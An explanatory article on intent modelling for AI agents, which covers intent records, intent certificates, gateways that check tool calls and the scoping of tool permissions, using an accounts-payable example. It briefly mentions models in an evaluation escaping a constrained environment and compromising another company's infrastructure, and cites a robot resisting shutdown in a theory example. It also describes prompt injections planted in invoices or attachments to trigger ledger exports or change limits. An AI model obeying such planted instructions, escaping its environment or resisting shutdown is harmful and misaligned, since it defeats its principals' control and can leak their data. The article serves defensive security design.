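# Intent modelling for AI agents: describing what an agent is meant to do, with which tools and on which data

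## What an intent model is and why permissions alone do not supply it

An intent model is a written description of what an AI agent should achieve, how it should do the work, which tools it may use and which data it may access. People who run agents, or programs working for them, can use it to check each action against the purpose of the job. The idea comes from access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which data.

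An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as looking up a record or sending a message. The agent acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation. (Older security writing, such as Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, uses "principal" for the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, which for an agent would often be the account it runs under.) To use most tools, the agent needs a credential, such as a key or an access token, which the system holding the data checks before it responds. An agent's static permissions are everything its credentials allow, whatever the current task.

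For example, a finance department asks its accounts-payable agent to match June's supplier invoices to purchase orders and draft payments of up to 5,000 euros each. The agent has eight tools: `read_invoice`, `read_purchase_order`, `read_supplier`, `match_invoice`, `create_payment_draft`, `approve_payment`, `export_ledger` and `send_email`.

Suppose that halfway through the June job the agent calls `export_ledger` and copies the company's entire ledger, which nobody asked it to do. The export succeeds because the credential is valid and covers exports, which the finance department wants at year end. No access control has malfunctioned.

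In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) write that ordinary authorisation rarely models whether the user's request justifies a function call. The gateway, a server between the agent and the company's systems, normally checks whether a given token may call a given function. Static permissions, in their words, describe "what an integration may ever do, not what it should do for this request".

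The gap between permissions and intent mattered less with older software. A developer wrote the calling program, the program did the same thing every time, and its purpose was in effect built into the code. An agent chooses its calls as it goes, based on the conversation, documents it has retrieved and the output of earlier tools. Any of these can carry a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent reads and meant to redirect it. If a line of text in a supplier's invoice triggers a ledger export, the credential check receives the same information as it would for a legitimate export at year end.

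Taking `export_ledger` away from the agent is the right solution if the agent never needs it. It is a poor solution if the agent needs the tool in December but not in June, unless the company is willing to issue new credentials for each piece of work. Removing tools also doesn't stop an agent from using the right tool with the wrong values. Zhu and Wang describe a user who asks for a new entry of 23.50 and an agent that submits 2350 through the function that the request called for.

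Zhu and Wang acknowledge that access control can be more precise than a list of allowed functions. Some systems decide based on attributes of the user, the data and the moment, and some credentials carry conditions that narrow them further each time they are passed on. These mechanisms can enforce the bounds of a request, but someone has to write those bounds down first. In June, the company has no statement of which invoices and steps the job covers, or of its ceiling.

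### Four parts, two levels

An intent model has four parts. The goal is the result the principal wants, such as matching June's invoices and drafting payments for those that match. The expected behaviour is the rough course the work should take, in this case reading and matching invoices before drafting payments. The permitted tools are the functions the agent may call for this purpose, and the permitted data are the records and fields it may read or change with those tools.

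The parts overlap a little, but none is redundant. The ledger export breaks the limit on tools. If the agent drafts a payment for a May invoice, it uses a permitted tool on the wrong data. If it drafts payments before matching them, the tools and data are both allowed, but the order defeats the purpose of matching. An agent that reads June's invoices all day and drafts nothing breaks no limit, so the problem can be detected only by checking its behaviour against the goal.

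Together, the limits define a scope, the set of actions and data that a task authorises. Token standards use "scope" differently, to mean a standing permission. An action is out of scope if the principal did not authorise it, even if it serves the goal. For example, approving the payments as well as drafting them would be out of scope, even though it would finish the job faster.

The same four parts apply at two levels. A mission is the standing purpose for which an organisation deploys an agent, here the handling of supplier invoices, and it may hold for months. A task is one piece of work within the mission, such as the June matching. The written, checkable entry that fixes the goal and limits of a single mission or a single task is an intent record. An action should go ahead only if it falls inside all the layers:

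allowed now = static permissions ∩ mission ∩ task

The sign ∩ stands for what the sets have in common, so each layer can remove possibilities and none can add any. Zhu and Wang build their system on a rule of this shape for a single request:

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

Here u is the user's request, a is the application through which the agent connects, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". If the June task needs a tool that the mission excludes, the request cannot add it, and someone with authority over the mission has to change it.

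An intent model needs both levels. If it contains only the mission, the June export passes, because handling invoices includes exports in some months. If it contains only task records, an employee could ask the accounts-payable agent to send marketing emails. The record for that request might be narrow and accurate, even though nobody deployed the agent to do that job.

### What "intent" refers to

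The word "intent" suggests a mental state, which causes a good deal of confusion. Zhu and Wang distinguish several meanings. Expressed intent is the request as the user states it in a channel the system trusts. Inferred intent is how a classifier or parser interprets the request. Authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that the company's static permissions and risk rules allow. The gateway uses these to produce and enforce an operational record, which Zhu and Wang call an intent certificate.

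A misread request can produce a record that allows too much. Suppose the finance department writes "draft payments" and the classifier takes it to mean "make payments", so the inferred intent includes approval. The next step is meant to remove the excess, but it removes only what the static permissions forbid, and this agent's credentials cover `approve_payment`. Approval therefore stays in the record. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that the way their gateway combines inferred intent with static permissions keeps a record within those permissions, but that keeping it within the user's request depends on how faithful the interpretation is. They name the precision of the record as the main remaining bottleneck.

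An agent's own intention is different from what its principal wants. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a causal definition of it. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that action also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he could have the money without it. He foresaw the loss of the car, but it was a side effect, because he would want the fire just as much if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The definition also counts means to an end as intended, so a robot that resists shutdown because it must stay on to fetch the coffee intends to resist shutdown. Intention also depends on what the agent believes.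 If Louis sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle, he wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to cause this death.

Security work mostly settles for the principal's intent, partly because the definition of an agent's intention is hard to apply. It requires either a model of the agent's beliefs and preferences or a way of observing how the agent would adapt if circumstances were different. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version agrees with the one based on beliefs, but only under demanding assumptions, including that the agent is robustly optimal. A gateway, however, must decide immediately whether to allow a single proposed call. The damage also doesn't depend on intention. Alice has lost her car either way, and a leaked ledger does the same harm whether the agent wanted the ledger, picked the wrong tool or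 followed a planted instruction. The principal's request, by contrast, exists as text before the work begins, and people can inspect it and argue over it. Zhu and Wang tie even the principal's intent to "enforceable request content" and make no claim about the user's state of mind.

The drawback is that comparing an agent's actions with the intent model would not distinguish an agent doing its job from one pursuing some aim of its own entirely through permitted actions.

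### Whose intent counts

Several parties shape what the accounts-payable agent is meant to do. A clerk types the request, but a software firm may have built the agent, a finance department has assigned it a job, and the company has payment rules that bind everyone. *Governing AI Agent Behavior*, a Microsoft framework (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026), distinguishes four corresponding kinds of intent. User intent is the task the person wants done. Developer intent is what the agent is designed to do, including its technical limits. Role-based intent is the agent's job in a particular organisation and the authority that comes with it. Organisational intent consists of policies, legal duties and security standards.

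Developer intent and role intent are the easiest to confuse, and a travel assistant in the Microsoft framework shows the difference. Its developer built it to recommend destinations, generate itineraries and give travel tips, and to help only with travel. A company then deploys it for customers planning a trip to France. In that role it may not make bookings or payments, must treat food preferences as sensitive information, and must pass multi-country trips to a human colleague. None of these limits follows from the developer's design, and another company could give the same software a different role.

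When the layers conflict, Copty and colleagues give priority to organisational intent, followed by role, developer and user intent. An agent should refuse a request that conflicts with organisational or role intent, or refer it to a human reviewer. If a request is permissible, the agent should ask for clarification when it is unclear, and otherwise can proceed and explain what it did. For instance, their email-sorting agent must not send replies without explicit authorisation, even when the user tells it to.

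The ranking often makes no difference, because when every layer only forbids things, an action may proceed if no layer forbids it, whatever the order of checking. The ranking matters when two layers make incompatible demands. For example, the developer may have designed the accounts-payable agent to email each supplier a confirmation, while company policy bans automated email to suppliers. Under the Microsoft order, the policy overrides the developer's design. Copty and colleagues offer this order as guidance for enterprises and report no tests of it. It fits an employer's tool well enough, but when a private person runs an agent for herself, there may be no organisation to put at the top.

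The four kinds of intent fit the two levels fairly well. Organisation, role and developer intent together determine the mission, and the user's request determines the task.

### Older ideas behind it

The oldest precursor of the intent model is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper (pages reproduced for a computer security course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. Two related principles also carry over. Fail-safe defaults means basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that anything the designers forgot stays inaccessible. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object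 and being suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

The principle of least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because its job changes with each request. An administrator can work out the necessary privileges once for a program with one fixed function, but the minimal set for an agent's whole year of work is far too large for an afternoon in June. On that afternoon, `export_ledger` is an over-grant, a permission that the task does not need, although nobody made a mistake in granting it. Saltzer and Schroeder came close to addressing this with the "prescript", which their glossary defines as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. The rule gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed at all.

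Purpose-based access control regulates the use of personal data by purpose. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, extended a model they had recently proposed for relational databases. Byun and Li describe that model at length in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*. They observe that traditional access control deals with which user performs which action on which data, while a privacy policy deals with which data are used for which purpose. For example, a company that promises to use customer details for billing has not said who may open the file. In their model, each data item is labelled with its intended purposes, each request has an access purpose, and the system compares the two.

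The comparison is exact. Purposes form a tree, from general at the top to specific at the bottom. A data item has a set of allowed purposes, AIP, and a set of prohibited ones, PIP, and the purposes it finally admits are

IP* = AIP↓ − PIP↕

The arrow ↓ adds all the more specific purposes beneath those in the set, and ↕ adds the purposes both beneath and above. Access goes ahead only if the access purpose is in IP*. A prohibition also covers the more general purposes above it. For example, if a customer allows every use except marketing by third parties, a request for "marketing" fails because marketing in general includes the kind she ruled out, while a request for administration succeeds.

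Byun and Li consider three ways for a system to learn the purpose of a request. Users can state their purpose, which requires trusting them completely. The company can register each application under a purpose, which fails for complex applications that use data for several purposes. Or the system can infer the purpose from context, such as the user's role and the time of day, which may be hard to do both accurately and efficiently. They chose to have users state their purpose, with a check that the user's role entitles them to it.

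The options look worse for agents. An agent's statement of its purpose is unreliable if an injected instruction can shape it, and registration cannot handle a general-purpose agent. The remaining option is to infer the purpose from the wording of the principal's request, but accuracy is still a problem.

Specification-based intrusion detection was an early way of modelling expected behaviour. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) dealt with programs that run with an administrator's powers and were common targets for intruders. Existing detection methods relied on knowing a program's weaknesses in advance. Ko's group instead specified how each program should behave, given its function and the system's security policy, and a monitor reported any execution that departed from the specification. The group reported that its prototype caught several known attacks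 instantly, but known attacks are a modest test of a method whose appeal is that it needs no prior knowledge of the weakness. The specifications were also short, which is easier to achieve for a Unix utility than for an agent that may reach the same result in many ways.

Of the four parts, the goal has the least precedent. A purpose such as "shipping" or "billing" is a category, so it cannot be used to tell whether June's invoices are finished.

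### A product label in 2026

During 2026 vendors also began selling products as "intent-based", though they and their advisers use the term in different senses. According to Help Net Security's *Token Security advances AI agent protection with intent-based controls*, published in March, Token Security introduced "intent-based AI agent security", a product that fits an agent's permissions to its purpose and flags or constrains actions beyond it. These are the vendor's claims, without test results. The product draws on both "declared and observed" intent, and the use of observed intent deserves some suspicion. If a record of what an agent has done helps define what it ought to do, then exporting the ledger every month for half a year may come to look like part of the agent's purpose.

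The Microsoft framework appeared in the same month and treats intent mainly as layers of requirements to document and enforce. Zhu and Wang, writing in June, treat it as a short-lived record drawn from a single request. The research firm Forrester, in a 2026 blog post, argues that a prompt is not intent and defines "agentic intent" as the relationship between an assigned objective, its constraints and the path of action that the agent selects over time. Its five layers are close to Microsoft's four plus "agent intent", the path the agent chose. Forrester illustrates this with an OpenAI evaluation in which models pursuing a benchmark objective escaped a constrained environment and compromised the production infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. The case shows why the path deserves scrutiny, but Forrester's definition makes the agent's conduct part of intent. An intent model has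 to stay separate from that conduct so that people can compare the two.

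## Writing the goal down as a record that can be checked

A program can check a tool call against a list of definite limits far more reliably than against a sentence such as "match June's invoices and draft the payments". In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) use the term "intent compilation" for turning a partially specified human purpose into artefacts that can be inspected and that bind execution. They contrast closed worlds, where the problem largely comes with a way to check the result, with open ones such as institutions, where it does not. The word "compilation" slightly overstates the similarity, because a compiler starts from a complete program, while the request about invoices leaves out much of what the record needs.

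The procedure has six steps: collect the sources of intent, decide which channels may define it, turn the prose into fields, settle conflicts between principals, have someone approve the result, and set an expiry.

### Sources and channels

The accounts-payable agent's goal comes from three sources, which are the finance department's purpose in deploying it, the company's payment rules, and the clerk's request. Nobody wrote the first two with a gateway in mind. The deployment purpose may be one line in a project proposal, and the payment rules were probably written for people who know what a credit note is. The request gives the month and the ceiling, and the rules add what the clerk wouldn't think to mention, for example that whoever prepares a payment may not approve it.

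The agent also reads a lot of text that none of its principals wrote. Zhu and Wang let only an authenticated user message, together with trusted details about the request, define an intent certificate. They treat attachments, retrieved text, web pages, tool outputs, the agent's own earlier messages and its long-term memory as untrusted. The agent may use these to plan its work, but they cannot authorise anything.

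Anyone who can write to a channel that defines intent can give the agent authority, and every supplier can write to the invoice channel. The agent needs the amount and purchase order number from the invoice, but only the principals set the bounds those values must fall within. If the invoice total is 4,100 euros, the payment draft should be for 4,100 euros. If the invoice also contains a line setting the supplier's limit to 50,000 euros, the agent keeps the existing limit.

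The agent's own messages can also carry an attacker's instruction, because the agent may repeat what it has read. Suppose an attacker plants a request for a ledger export in an invoice, and the agent reads it and writes in its notes that the user also wants the export. If the gateway accepted those notes as a statement of intent, it would treat the attacker's instruction as the company's.

Attacks of this type are prominent in industry guidance. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and the first entry is "agent goal hijack". LatticeFlow, which publishes the list as a set of controls, describes goal hijack as the manipulation of an agent's objectives, task selection or decisions through means such as prompt injection, deceptive tool outputs and forged messages between agents.

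OWASP advises treating even the user's text as untrusted, which conflicts only partly with letting the user define the intent. In Zhu and Wang's design, the user's message can only narrow what the static permissions already allow, so a malicious user can't gain access beyond those permissions. Pasted text is a more practical problem. If the clerk copies a supplier's email into the chat window, the supplier's words become part of the trusted message. Zhu and Wang assume that the system can keep the channels separate, which an ordinary chat box doesn't guarantee.

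### From prose to fields

Suppose an agent's deployment purpose is "handle invoices". Drafting a payment of 48,000 euros for an invoice from May fits that purpose, but so does approving the payment or exporting every invoice since 2019. A program couldn't use the phrase to justify stopping any of these actions, and two people in the finance department might well disagree about whether it covers each one.

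The author repairs the field by replacing the verb with action classes (read, match, create a payment draft) and the noun with a collection and dates (supplier invoices dated 1 to 30 June). The author then adds the ceiling and the effects that must not occur. The draft for the May invoice now fails on two fields, and the gateway can report which. A good test of any field is whether two people would agree on whether a proposed call satisfies it.

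Some limits are hard to write in a form that a program can check. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* divides a record into a goal in ordinary language, constraints that a program can evaluate, and written guidance for borderline cases. In its example, "be financially responsible" becomes a rule that the agent may recommend spending if the company has at least six months of cash left, and must otherwise refer the matter to the chief financial officer. For the June job, "at most 5,000 euros" is a constraint, and "be wary of invoices that press for payment today" is guidance.

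In Haryanto's proposed design, a program first checks the action against the constraints. A second language model then judges the action against the guidance, and it can turn an approval into a refusal or a referral but not the reverse. If someone fools the second model, the constraints still hold. Haryanto describes benchmarks for testing the design but reports no results.

### Conflicts, approval and expiry

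The Microsoft framework ranks organisational intent above the agent's role, the developer's design and the user's request. Whoever writes the record has to apply such a ranking to particular cases. Most conflicts are between a request and a restriction, and these are easy to resolve. If the clerk asks for drafts for all June invoices but the legal department has frozen payments to one supplier, the record excludes that supplier and the agent prepares the other drafts.

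Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, give a stricter rule for two layers of policy. The lower policy may add requirements to those of the root policy, but it may not remove, weaken, rename or reinterpret any of them. Without the ban on reinterpretation, a department could keep a rule that requires "verification" but redefine the word to mean only a quick look at the letterhead.

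A conflict between two duties is harder to resolve. Suppose company policy requires payment within thirty days, but the legal department's freeze runs past the deadline. Taking the stricter rule doesn't help, because one rule requires the payment that the other forbids. Haryanto requires a written order of precedence between mandates and, if they can't be reconciled, a referral to a human. He also lists the exact meaning of overlapping mandates among the questions that need more analysis. It is better to settle such a conflict while writing the record, because otherwise the agent will run into it partway through the job and have to choose.

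Someone with authority then approves the record. In Haryanto's scheme, an accountable person such as a chief financial officer or a senior doctor does this, and the agent cannot create, change or revoke the record. If an agent could edit its own limits, anyone who injected an instruction could edit them too. The approver should also see the finished fields. According to Bernstein's *Intent capsules*, the documentation of a tool that runs agents unattended, approving such a run "approves a sentence, not a contract".

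If people had to read a new record for every request, they would soon stop reading them. Instead, a manager can carefully approve the mission record once, software can generate task records within its limits, and a person can confirm the risky ones.

The expiry limits how long a faulty or stolen record can be used. Zhu and Wang let a certificate expire after a set time, after a number of conversational turns, or once the authorised effect has occurred. Their sample certificate lasts five minutes. Matching a month of invoices may take much longer, so the June record needs a later expiry or a way to be re-issued.

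The finished record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Every June supplier invoice has either a payment draft or a hold with a reason | Request |
| Action classes | Read, match, create a payment draft | Request, within the mission |
| Resources | Supplier invoices, the purchase orders they cite, the records of those suppliers | Request and mission |
| Period | Invoice dates from 1 to 30 June 2026 | Request, clarified by the clerk |
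| Amount | At most 5,000 euros per draft, tax included; one draft per invoice | Request and payment rules |
| Forbidden effects | Approving payments, exporting the ledger, sending email | Payment rules and mission |
| Routing | Draft if the invoice matches and is within the limit; hold if it is unmatched, over the limit, in another currency or shows new bank details | Payment rules |
| Referrals and approval | Head of accounts payable | Mission |
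| Expiry | When the goal is met, or at 18:00 on 10 July 2026 if that is earlier | Set at approval |

Several of these entries answer questions the request left open. "June's invoices" could mean those dated, received or due in June. "Up to 5,000 euros each" would let the agent split an invoice for 9,000 euros into two drafts, so the record allows only one draft per invoice. The list of forbidden effects is a safeguard in case someone makes the allowed list too broad, since the gateway should already refuse anything outside the allowed classes.

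### Intent certificates

Zhu and Wang automate much of this procedure for single requests. Their gateway builds on OpenPort, a protocol from an earlier paper of theirs. OpenPort applies static permissions and turns an agent's changes into drafts for review.

The gateway first computes a hash of the user's request, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. A classifier, which can be a set of rules, a language model or a mixture, assigns the request to one or more of ten classes: read, summarise, transform, create, update, delete, export, delegate, admin and unknown. It also extracts the resources the user named and the largest effect the request justifies, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The gateway adds an expiry and ties the certificate to one user, application and key, so that nobody can use it from another account. In the full design it also records the versions of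 the static policy and the tool list, since a tool's effect can change while its name stays the same.

The certificate comes into play twice. Before the agent plans anything, the gateway removes tools that the request does not justify from the list the agent sees. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway checks both the tool and the values submitted to it. It keeps the session's authority within the static permissions by demanding three things of every call, where ∧ means "and":

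eligible = allowed by static policy ∧ certificate valid ∧ call consistent with certificate

The static policy is always one of the conditions, so even an attacker who controls the classifier cannot get a tool that the credentials exclude.

The gateway can execute an eligible call immediately, ask for confirmation, turn it into a draft, or run a preflight, which works out the impact in advance and ties any approval to those exact values. Only requests with high confidence and low risk qualify for immediate execution. If a call is inconsistent with the certificate, the gateway refuses it or asks the user to clarify.

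Zhu and Wang illustrate the system with five requests:

| Request | What the certificate covers | What the gateway stops |
|---|---|---|
| Show this period's records and summarise any anomalies | Reading and summarising records from the period | An export, even if the agent calls the hidden tool by name |
| Create an entry for yesterday with an amount of 23.50 | A draft of one entry, up to 23.50 plus a small tolerance | An amount of 2350, another date or unrelated bulk data |
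| Delete record rec-123 because it is a duplicate | Deletion of that record, after a preflight | A switch to rec-124, before or after the preflight |
| Summarise an attachment, which contains an order to export all records | Reading and summarising | The export |
| Find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve | Reading and summarising at first, and deletion later under a separate certificate | Any deletion before the user has chosen a record |

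The last request is compound. A certificate broad enough for the whole sentence would permit deletions while the agent was still searching, which is also when it reads the most untrusted text. The gateway therefore splits the request:

C₁ = {read, summarise}  
C₂ = {delete}, with explicit approval

It issues C₂ only after the user has picked a particular record and confirmed the deletion. If it cannot split a request with confidence, it should ask for clarification or send the action to draft review. The same approach would work if a clerk asked the accounts-payable agent to "draft the payments and approve the ones I choose", although this company's payment rules would not allow the second certificate.

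### Test results

Zhu and Wang first tested the enforcement without using a model for interpretation. They generated 176 synthetic tasks from templates, 102 benign and 74 either attacks or ambiguous requests, and wrote the correct certificates themselves. With OpenPort alone, all 74 ended with an unjustified high-risk tool visible to the agent or an unjustified draft or action accepted. With the certificates added, none did, and the gateway hid about three-quarters of the tools on average. Benign tasks ended in completion or a reviewable draft 86% of the time, down from 100%, because the gateway asked for clarification on the rest.

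This is good evidence that the gateway applies a certificate correctly when the certificate itself is correct, but weaker evidence of protection in practice, because the same two people wrote the tasks, the certificates and the scoring standard.

In the more informative test, three open-weight language models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B) did the interpretation. Each went through 34 synthetic tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials. In each trial, the same model wrote the certificate and planned the tool calls. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway accepted 40 drafts (20%) that did not fit the request. The rate ranged from 9% for Llama to 27% for Qwen, and none of the 40 drafts led to a completed action.

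Zhu and Wang still count the drafts as failures because each one stays in the system, takes up a reviewer's time and may mislead the reviewer. In a long approval queue, a payment draft for 50,000 euros looks much like the other drafts around it.

The absence of completed harm cannot be credited to the certificates alone. OpenPort without them also completed no unsafe actions in the 176-task test, because it diverts risky changes to drafts. Zhu and Wang did not run the three models without certificates, and they acknowledge that the certificates' separate effect is therefore unknown.

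The system was also not very useful to honest users. None of the 108 benign trials finished without review, and 36 produced a draft. In 67 of the other 72, the agent made a malformed call, such as an update with badly formatted values. The June job is a favourable case in one respect, because the clerk asked for a payment draft. A draft leaves the work unfinished for someone who wants a record updated.

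### Why precision is the bottleneck

The models were much better at identifying the kind of action a user wanted than its limits. In a separate test with 55 requests per model, they chose the right action classes in 73% to 85% of cases, but the right resource limits in only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS-120B was the best at extracting limits, but it still marked 86% of high-risk requests as suitable for immediate execution. The gateway's fixed rules override that label, but they cannot restore a limit that the model left out.

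The 40 accepted drafts follow the same pattern. In 24 of them, the agent submitted an inflated amount. The certificate had no enforceable limit in 15 of these and an inadequate one in the other nine. In the other 16 drafts, a misleading tool description steered the agent towards a deletion disguised as the creation of a record.

The contrast is clearest in a smaller test of 12 tasks modelled on published benchmarks, where all six trials with injected instructions ended in a clarification or a block, but all three with inflated amounts got through. The numbers are tiny, but a plausible explanation is that even a crude certificate catches an injected order to export data because the order changes the class of the action. An inflated amount doesn't change the class, so only an exact limit will catch it.

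Zhu and Wang's formal model makes the same point. Let C be the certificate and u the request, correctly understood. I⁺ stands for the allowed action classes, I⁻ for the forbidden ones, and B(x) for the statement that x is within bounds. The certificate is at least as tight as the request if

I⁺_C ⊆ I⁺_u, I⁻_C ⊇ I⁻_u, and B_C(x) ⇒ B_u(x) for every x

The certificate allows no extra classes, forbids everything the request rules out, and accepts no value the request excludes. A certificate with no amount limit fails the last condition because it accepts every amount. Keeping the agent within the request also requires a sound estimate of what each tool will do.

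Zhu and Wang rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules for limits, which removed all the unsafe drafts but also more than half of the benign ones. Rejecting certificates without proper bounds reduced the unsafe drafts from 40 to 15. Adding a gate that translated the models' varied field names, such as "limit" and "itemLimit", into a standard form reduced them to zero. The benign drafts fell from 36 to 15. The result is also optimistic, because Zhu and Wang wrote the rules after studying the failures and did not run the models again. The three models were well behind the best available by mid-2026, and stronger ones may extract limits more accurately.

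For recurring work, a company can avoid some of the problem by having the clerk enter the month and the ceiling in a form, so that the classifier only has to recognise the type of job. Zhu and Wang similarly favour typed limits over placing more trust in a classifier's free-form output. Even an accurate classifier cannot recover a limit that the user never stated. If the clerk has not decided whether "June" refers to the invoice date or the due date, someone has to ask them.

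### Other record formats

An intent certificate covers one request, and the user declares the intent. Other formats cover a whole run or a single action, and in one of them the agent declares the intent.

Bernstein's intent capsule is a signed record that covers a run. The tool compiles it from a plan the operator has approved, and it lists the permitted action classes, the files the agent may write to, any outbound communication, a reference to the approved cost and an expiry. A fixed table, rather than a model, then assigns each logged event to an action class, so two people checking the same log will reach the same verdict. The capsule contains only a hash of the goal, which can be used later to prove which sentence the operator approved but not to judge whether an action served it. It also has no field for a payment amount. By default, the tool warns about departures from the capsule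 but does not block them.

Wu and colleagues' execution grant is much narrower, covering one final action with all its values filled in, such as a transfer of 4,100 euros to a particular account. Before anyone issues a grant, the action must fit a trusted statement of intent, satisfy both layers of policy and have valid evidence for every requirement. A requirement is not met if its evidence is missing, expired or conflicting. If the supplier's bank details change after approval, the grant does not cover the altered payment.

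A grant also works only once. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, built a small implementation for financial transfers and ran 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant. Exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial. They do not claim that the statement of intent reflects what the person wanted, so a grant would still authorise a payment under a badly written record. A grant therefore needs something like an intent certificate before it, and any errors in that certificate carry over to the grant.

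Several related proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. None is an adopted standard. In one draft, a person or an organisation declares the intent in a signed token. The enforcement point that validates this token also issues a separate time-limited one, with a default window of 512 seconds. If validation fails, the system must cancel the action before it has any market or physical effect. Another draft, with Liu of Huawei as an author, covers what happens when several parties translate a goal into instructions and pass them on.

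In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) has the agent itself declare, before each action, which goal the action serves, what reasoning led to it and how confident the agent is. The system stores this statement in a tamper-evident log before the agent acts, and later checks that the action matched it. Any mismatch is sent to a human. Sato presents this as a complement to records that people sign in advance. It would be valuable for reconstructing a failure, because the agent cannot make up its explanation afterwards.

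Sato also wants to use the declaration in deciding whether to allow the action, for example by distinguishing an agent that follows a direct human instruction from one that acts on its own inference. That use conflicts with the rule about channels. An agent that has absorbed a planted instruction may sincerely report that a human asked for the ledger export, and then carry out the export exactly as declared. Only a record from the principal would show that nobody had asked for it.

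## Choosing the permitted tools for a task

The June record lists three action classes (read, match, create a payment draft), but a gateway allows or refuses calls to particular functions, so a person or program has to turn the task description into a list of tools. For the June job, that list should have five entries: `read_invoice`, `read_purchase_order`, `read_supplier`, `match_invoice` and `create_payment_draft`. `read_supplier` is easy to forget because the clerk's request doesn't mention supplier records. The agent needs those records to detect when an invoice shows new bank details, in which case it must hold the payment.

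### Four ways to write the list

An administrator can write a list of permitted tools for each role by hand. The list is predictable and easy to audit, and nothing in an invoice can change it. However, if a role needs `export_ledger` in December, the list also leaves it available in June, when the role doesn't need it.

Rules for each class of action are more precise. A table assigns each tool to a class, and the task's record lists the classes that apply. This takes little work once the table exists, but a mistake in the table affects every task. For example, exporting the ledger is a form of reading, but if someone puts `export_ledger` in the "read" class, every task that is allowed to read can also export the whole ledger.

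A company can also train a classifier on past tasks, each labelled with the tools it required. The classifier estimates how likely a new task is to need each tool. It can detect needs that people don't state, such as a need for supplier records, if the examples contain them. Someone has to label those examples, and the classifier's estimates come without explanations.

The fourth option is to have a language model write a policy for each task. The model can handle unforeseen jobs and add conditions on the values the agent submits. Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) takes this approach. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes it as generating policies just in time and evaluating the agent's actions against them. As with an intent certificate, only trusted text should shape the policy, so the policy-writing model should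 not read the suppliers' invoices.

A written policy also needs something to enforce it. Progent, another system from 2025, applies programmable privilege policies to tool calls. Its developers reported that agents remained largely as useful under these policies as before, according to *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026). PCAS, from 2026, compiles a policy written in Datalog, a logic programming language, into a layer that authorises actions. Noyan objects that someone must write and maintain this extra specification, and proposes deriving rules from the company's ordinary policy document instead. However, the rules in Noyan's own test were also handwritten.

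### Scoring over-grants and under-grants

Besides over-granting, a tool list can under-grant by leaving out tools the task needs. Noyan weights each permission by risk, from 3 for the most dangerous to 1 for the least, because a plain count of errors would treat an unneeded `read_invoice` the same as an unneeded `approve_payment`.

On that scale, `approve_payment`, `export_ledger` and `send_email` could have a weight of 3 each, `create_payment_draft` and `read_supplier` 2 each, and the other three tools 1 each. The weights add up to 16, of which the five tools for June account for 7. "Exposure removed" below is the share of the 16 points that belongs to tools a list leaves out.

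| List | Weight granted | Excess | Missing | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tools | 16 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Role list: all but `approve_payment` | 13 | 6 | 0 | 19% |
| The five tools June needs | 7 | 0 | 0 | 56% |
| Those five plus `export_ledger` | 10 | 3 | 0 | 38% |
| Those five without `read_supplier` | 5 | 0 | 2 | 69% |

The list without `read_supplier` removes the most exposure, but the agent can't do the job properly without that tool. An empty list would remove 100% of the exposure. The exposure figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the figure for missing tools.

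The two errors look different in practice. If `export_ledger` is on the list by mistake, the agent may still complete the June job perfectly, matching the invoices and drafting the payments without calling the extra tool. The mistake matters only when an invoice contains a prompt injection or the agent calls the wrong function. Until then, the only sign of it is that the log never shows a call to a tool on the list.

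Without `read_supplier`, the agent may report that it cannot check any bank details and put every invoice on hold, which wastes an afternoon but is easy to fix. It may also skip the check and draft payments to whatever account each invoice gives, including a forger's. An under-grant can therefore help an attacker when the missing tool is needed for a safety check. For most tools, though, Noyan is right that an under-grant harms the work but gives an attacker nothing to use.

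### Noyan's test of a combined system

Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The first is a role ceiling, a fixed list of permissions for each department. The second is a classifier that predicts from the task description which permissions the task requires. The third is a set of prohibitions on dangerous combinations. For example, an agent that can both read the database and make web requests could send the data out, so one rule removes the web request permission when both are present.

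The test data consist of 600 task prompts for a synthetic company with six departments. Each prompt is labelled with the minimum set of permissions it needs, out of fifteen. An expert who labelled prompts independently agreed almost completely with the original labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement). Four permissions are in the riskiest tier (weighted 3 points each), eight in the middle tier (2 points) and three in the lowest (1 point), so the full set totals 31 points.

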